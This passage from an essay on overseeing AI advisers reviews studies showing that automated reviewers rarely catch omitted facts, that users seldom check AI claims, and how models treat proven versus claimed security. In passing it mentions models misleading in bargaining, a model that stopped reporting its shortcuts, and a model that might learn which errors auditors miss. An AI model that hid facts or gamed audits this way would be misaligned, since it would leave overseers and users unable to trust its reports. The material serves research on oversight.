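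A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), measured how well language models detect omissions when the researchers know a fact is missing. The researchers made a flawed copy of each accurate note, removing a fact in 298 cases and adding or altering one in 202. They tested eight designs for an automated reviewer that reads the transcript and scores a note. Depending on the design, the reviewers told the flawed note from the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

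Rewording the instructions or combining several votes didn't solve the problem. The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because this turned a search for gaps into a series of specific checks. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones. Another version, which used more computation to check each fact separately, flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones. Both versions failed when another part of the note still referred to the missing fact, for example when the record of an examination was gone but the diagnosis mentioned its result.

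Suppose half of all notes have a fact missing. A note that the first version flags then has an 86% chance of being incomplete, and a note it passes still has a 40% chance. A biased expert facing this reviewer would have a 37% chance of exposure for each incomplete report. By the deterrence condition, an exposed expert would have to lose 1.7 times what it gains from the omission.

This remedy requires a complete record of what the expert knows. A reviewer with the transcript can list everything the note should contain. The foundation has no transcript of what its adviser learned, so it has to make the list from its own knowledge, and a non-expert's list will have gaps.

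The weakness at catching omissions may be specific to machines. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But doctors know what a note should contain, and many people who oversee AI systems lack similar knowledge of the output they review.

### Do users check what AI systems tell them?

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 answers from AI systems together with the user's next message. Users had shared the conversations publicly or agreed to let researchers use them. When an answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it, the user asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time.

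That is about 22% of replies in the study, which left out answers that received no reply. In the most skeptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers they replied to.

Most answers gave users nothing to inspect. Among answers that made a checkable claim, software detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9%, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small test, the software was right about two-thirds of the time. After correcting for this, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. The saved records may be missing some links that users saw.

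A phrase such as "according to official figures" is cheap talk, since a model can add it to any answer. If the user asks whether the model is sure, its reply is also cheap talk.

Users were more likely to question or dispute an answer that contained a web address. The study can't show whether the link encouraged them to look more closely or whether skeptical users had asked for links.

The records don't show whether users opened a source or searched elsewhere, so the 28.7% is a poor measure of how often users would catch a false claim. A user who opens the source, finds that it supports the answer and doesn't mention it is counted as accepting the answer without a check. Users can also question true statements and accept false ones.

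### How models respond to verified evidence

Language models also act on other people's claims, so it matters whether they can tell proof from unverified claims. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models act for an inventor trying to sell an idea. The model has to describe the invention to interest a buyer, but the buyer might steal the idea. A secure computing environment removes this risk by deleting the conversation if there is no deal.

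In some runs, only the instructions indicated whether the environment was secure. In others, the model also received the result of a hardware test that is supposed to certify this. Another model scored how much the seller revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the model learns about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The instructions describe it as not secure | 0.30 |
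| The instructions describe it as secure | 0.45 |
| The instructions describe it as secure, and the test passes | 0.47 |
| The instructions describe it as secure, and the test fails | 0.09 |

Merely stating that an environment was secure raised disclosure by 0.14, though such a statement should count for little because anyone can write it. A passed test added only 0.02 on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Seven revealed more after a passed test and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53. A failed test reduced disclosure in all ten models.

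The evidence in this experiment concerned the model's surroundings, and the researchers inferred what a model believed from how much it revealed. A model judging an adviser's report might respond differently. If it responded the same way, it would accept unproven claims too readily but react strongly to a refutation. A rival who can disprove false claims, like the second lawyer in Lipman and Seppi's example, would then help it more than an expert who volunteers proof of true ones.

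### Redactions that readers can see

Readers can sometimes see that evidence has been withheld. For example, an outside evaluator might use an AI company's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models are improving. Before the evaluator publishes the estimate, the company might redact much of the supporting evidence, saying it could help competitors.

The evaluator's readers, unlike the foundation in Dye's model, know that the withheld evidence exists. They still can't assume the worst, because the company's reason for the redactions would apply whether or not the evidence was flattering. Similarly, a cost of proof can keep an expert with decent news silent. Readers may also be unsure which way the company is biased, because an AI developer could want investors to think its progress is fast and regulators to think it is slow.

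Readers have another safeguard if the evaluator saw the evidence before making its estimate. They still have to trust the evaluator's judgment, but they don't have to trust the company's account of its own data. The redactions mainly prevent readers from checking how the evaluator reached its conclusion from the evidence.

The omissions in medical notes and the shortcuts that Google's model stopped mentioning are harder to deal with because nothing marks where a fact is missing. An overseer can make some omissions visible by giving the expert a form with a space for every result, so that an empty space works like a redaction. This may not be enough for a human overseer, since participants in Farina and Leccese's experiment didn't become more suspicious when they saw a blank next to a disclosed number. Software could instead reject any form with an empty space, but the expert could still fill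 it with something vague or false.

### Which assumptions do AI advisors meet?

The theory of checking assumes an expert who responds to the penalties it expects. Training can produce this response. The Google model and the bargaining models changed how they reported when the reward favored it. The evidence that models respond this way within a single conversation is much weaker. Bańka and Chudziak's trader produced few bad approvals whatever the penalty.

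A foundation that catches a model in a lie and ends the conversation may not make the model's next report any more honest. The penalty has to affect the developer, who can retrain the model and could lose customers.

| What the theory assumes | What the studies of AI systems found |
|---|---|
| The expert makes whatever report serves its interests | Models were candid in the Crawford and Sobel game, where vagueness didn't pay, and misleading in bargaining |
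| The expert responds to penalties | Training changed how models report, but audits had no clear effect within a conversation |
| The overseer knows which way the expert leans | The experiments set the expert's aims, but users of real systems may not know what a developer rewarded |
| The overseer notices missing evidence | Automated reviewers did little better than chance unless they worked from a list of facts |
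| The overseer trusts proof more than talk | All ten models responded to a failed test, but their responses to a passed one varied widely |
| The expert can't predict which errors the overseer will miss | No direct test |

None of these experiments tested whether an AI expert discloses what it knows when silence is taken as a sign of bad news. Researchers could test this with the number game that Jin and colleagues used, with a language model as the expert and an overseer who assumes the lowest number whenever the model shows nothing. If the model still hid many of its higher numbers, it would depart from the theory as some human experts do.

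Researchers could test deterrence by training copies of one model under different audit rates, some too low to make honesty the better strategy and some high enough. They would count the false statements in every part of each copy's reports, including the parts auditors never check. If the theory holds, the copies trained under the higher rates should make far fewer false statements throughout. A copy might instead learn which errors auditors overlook and make more of those. Its audit results would then improve while its reports became less reliable.
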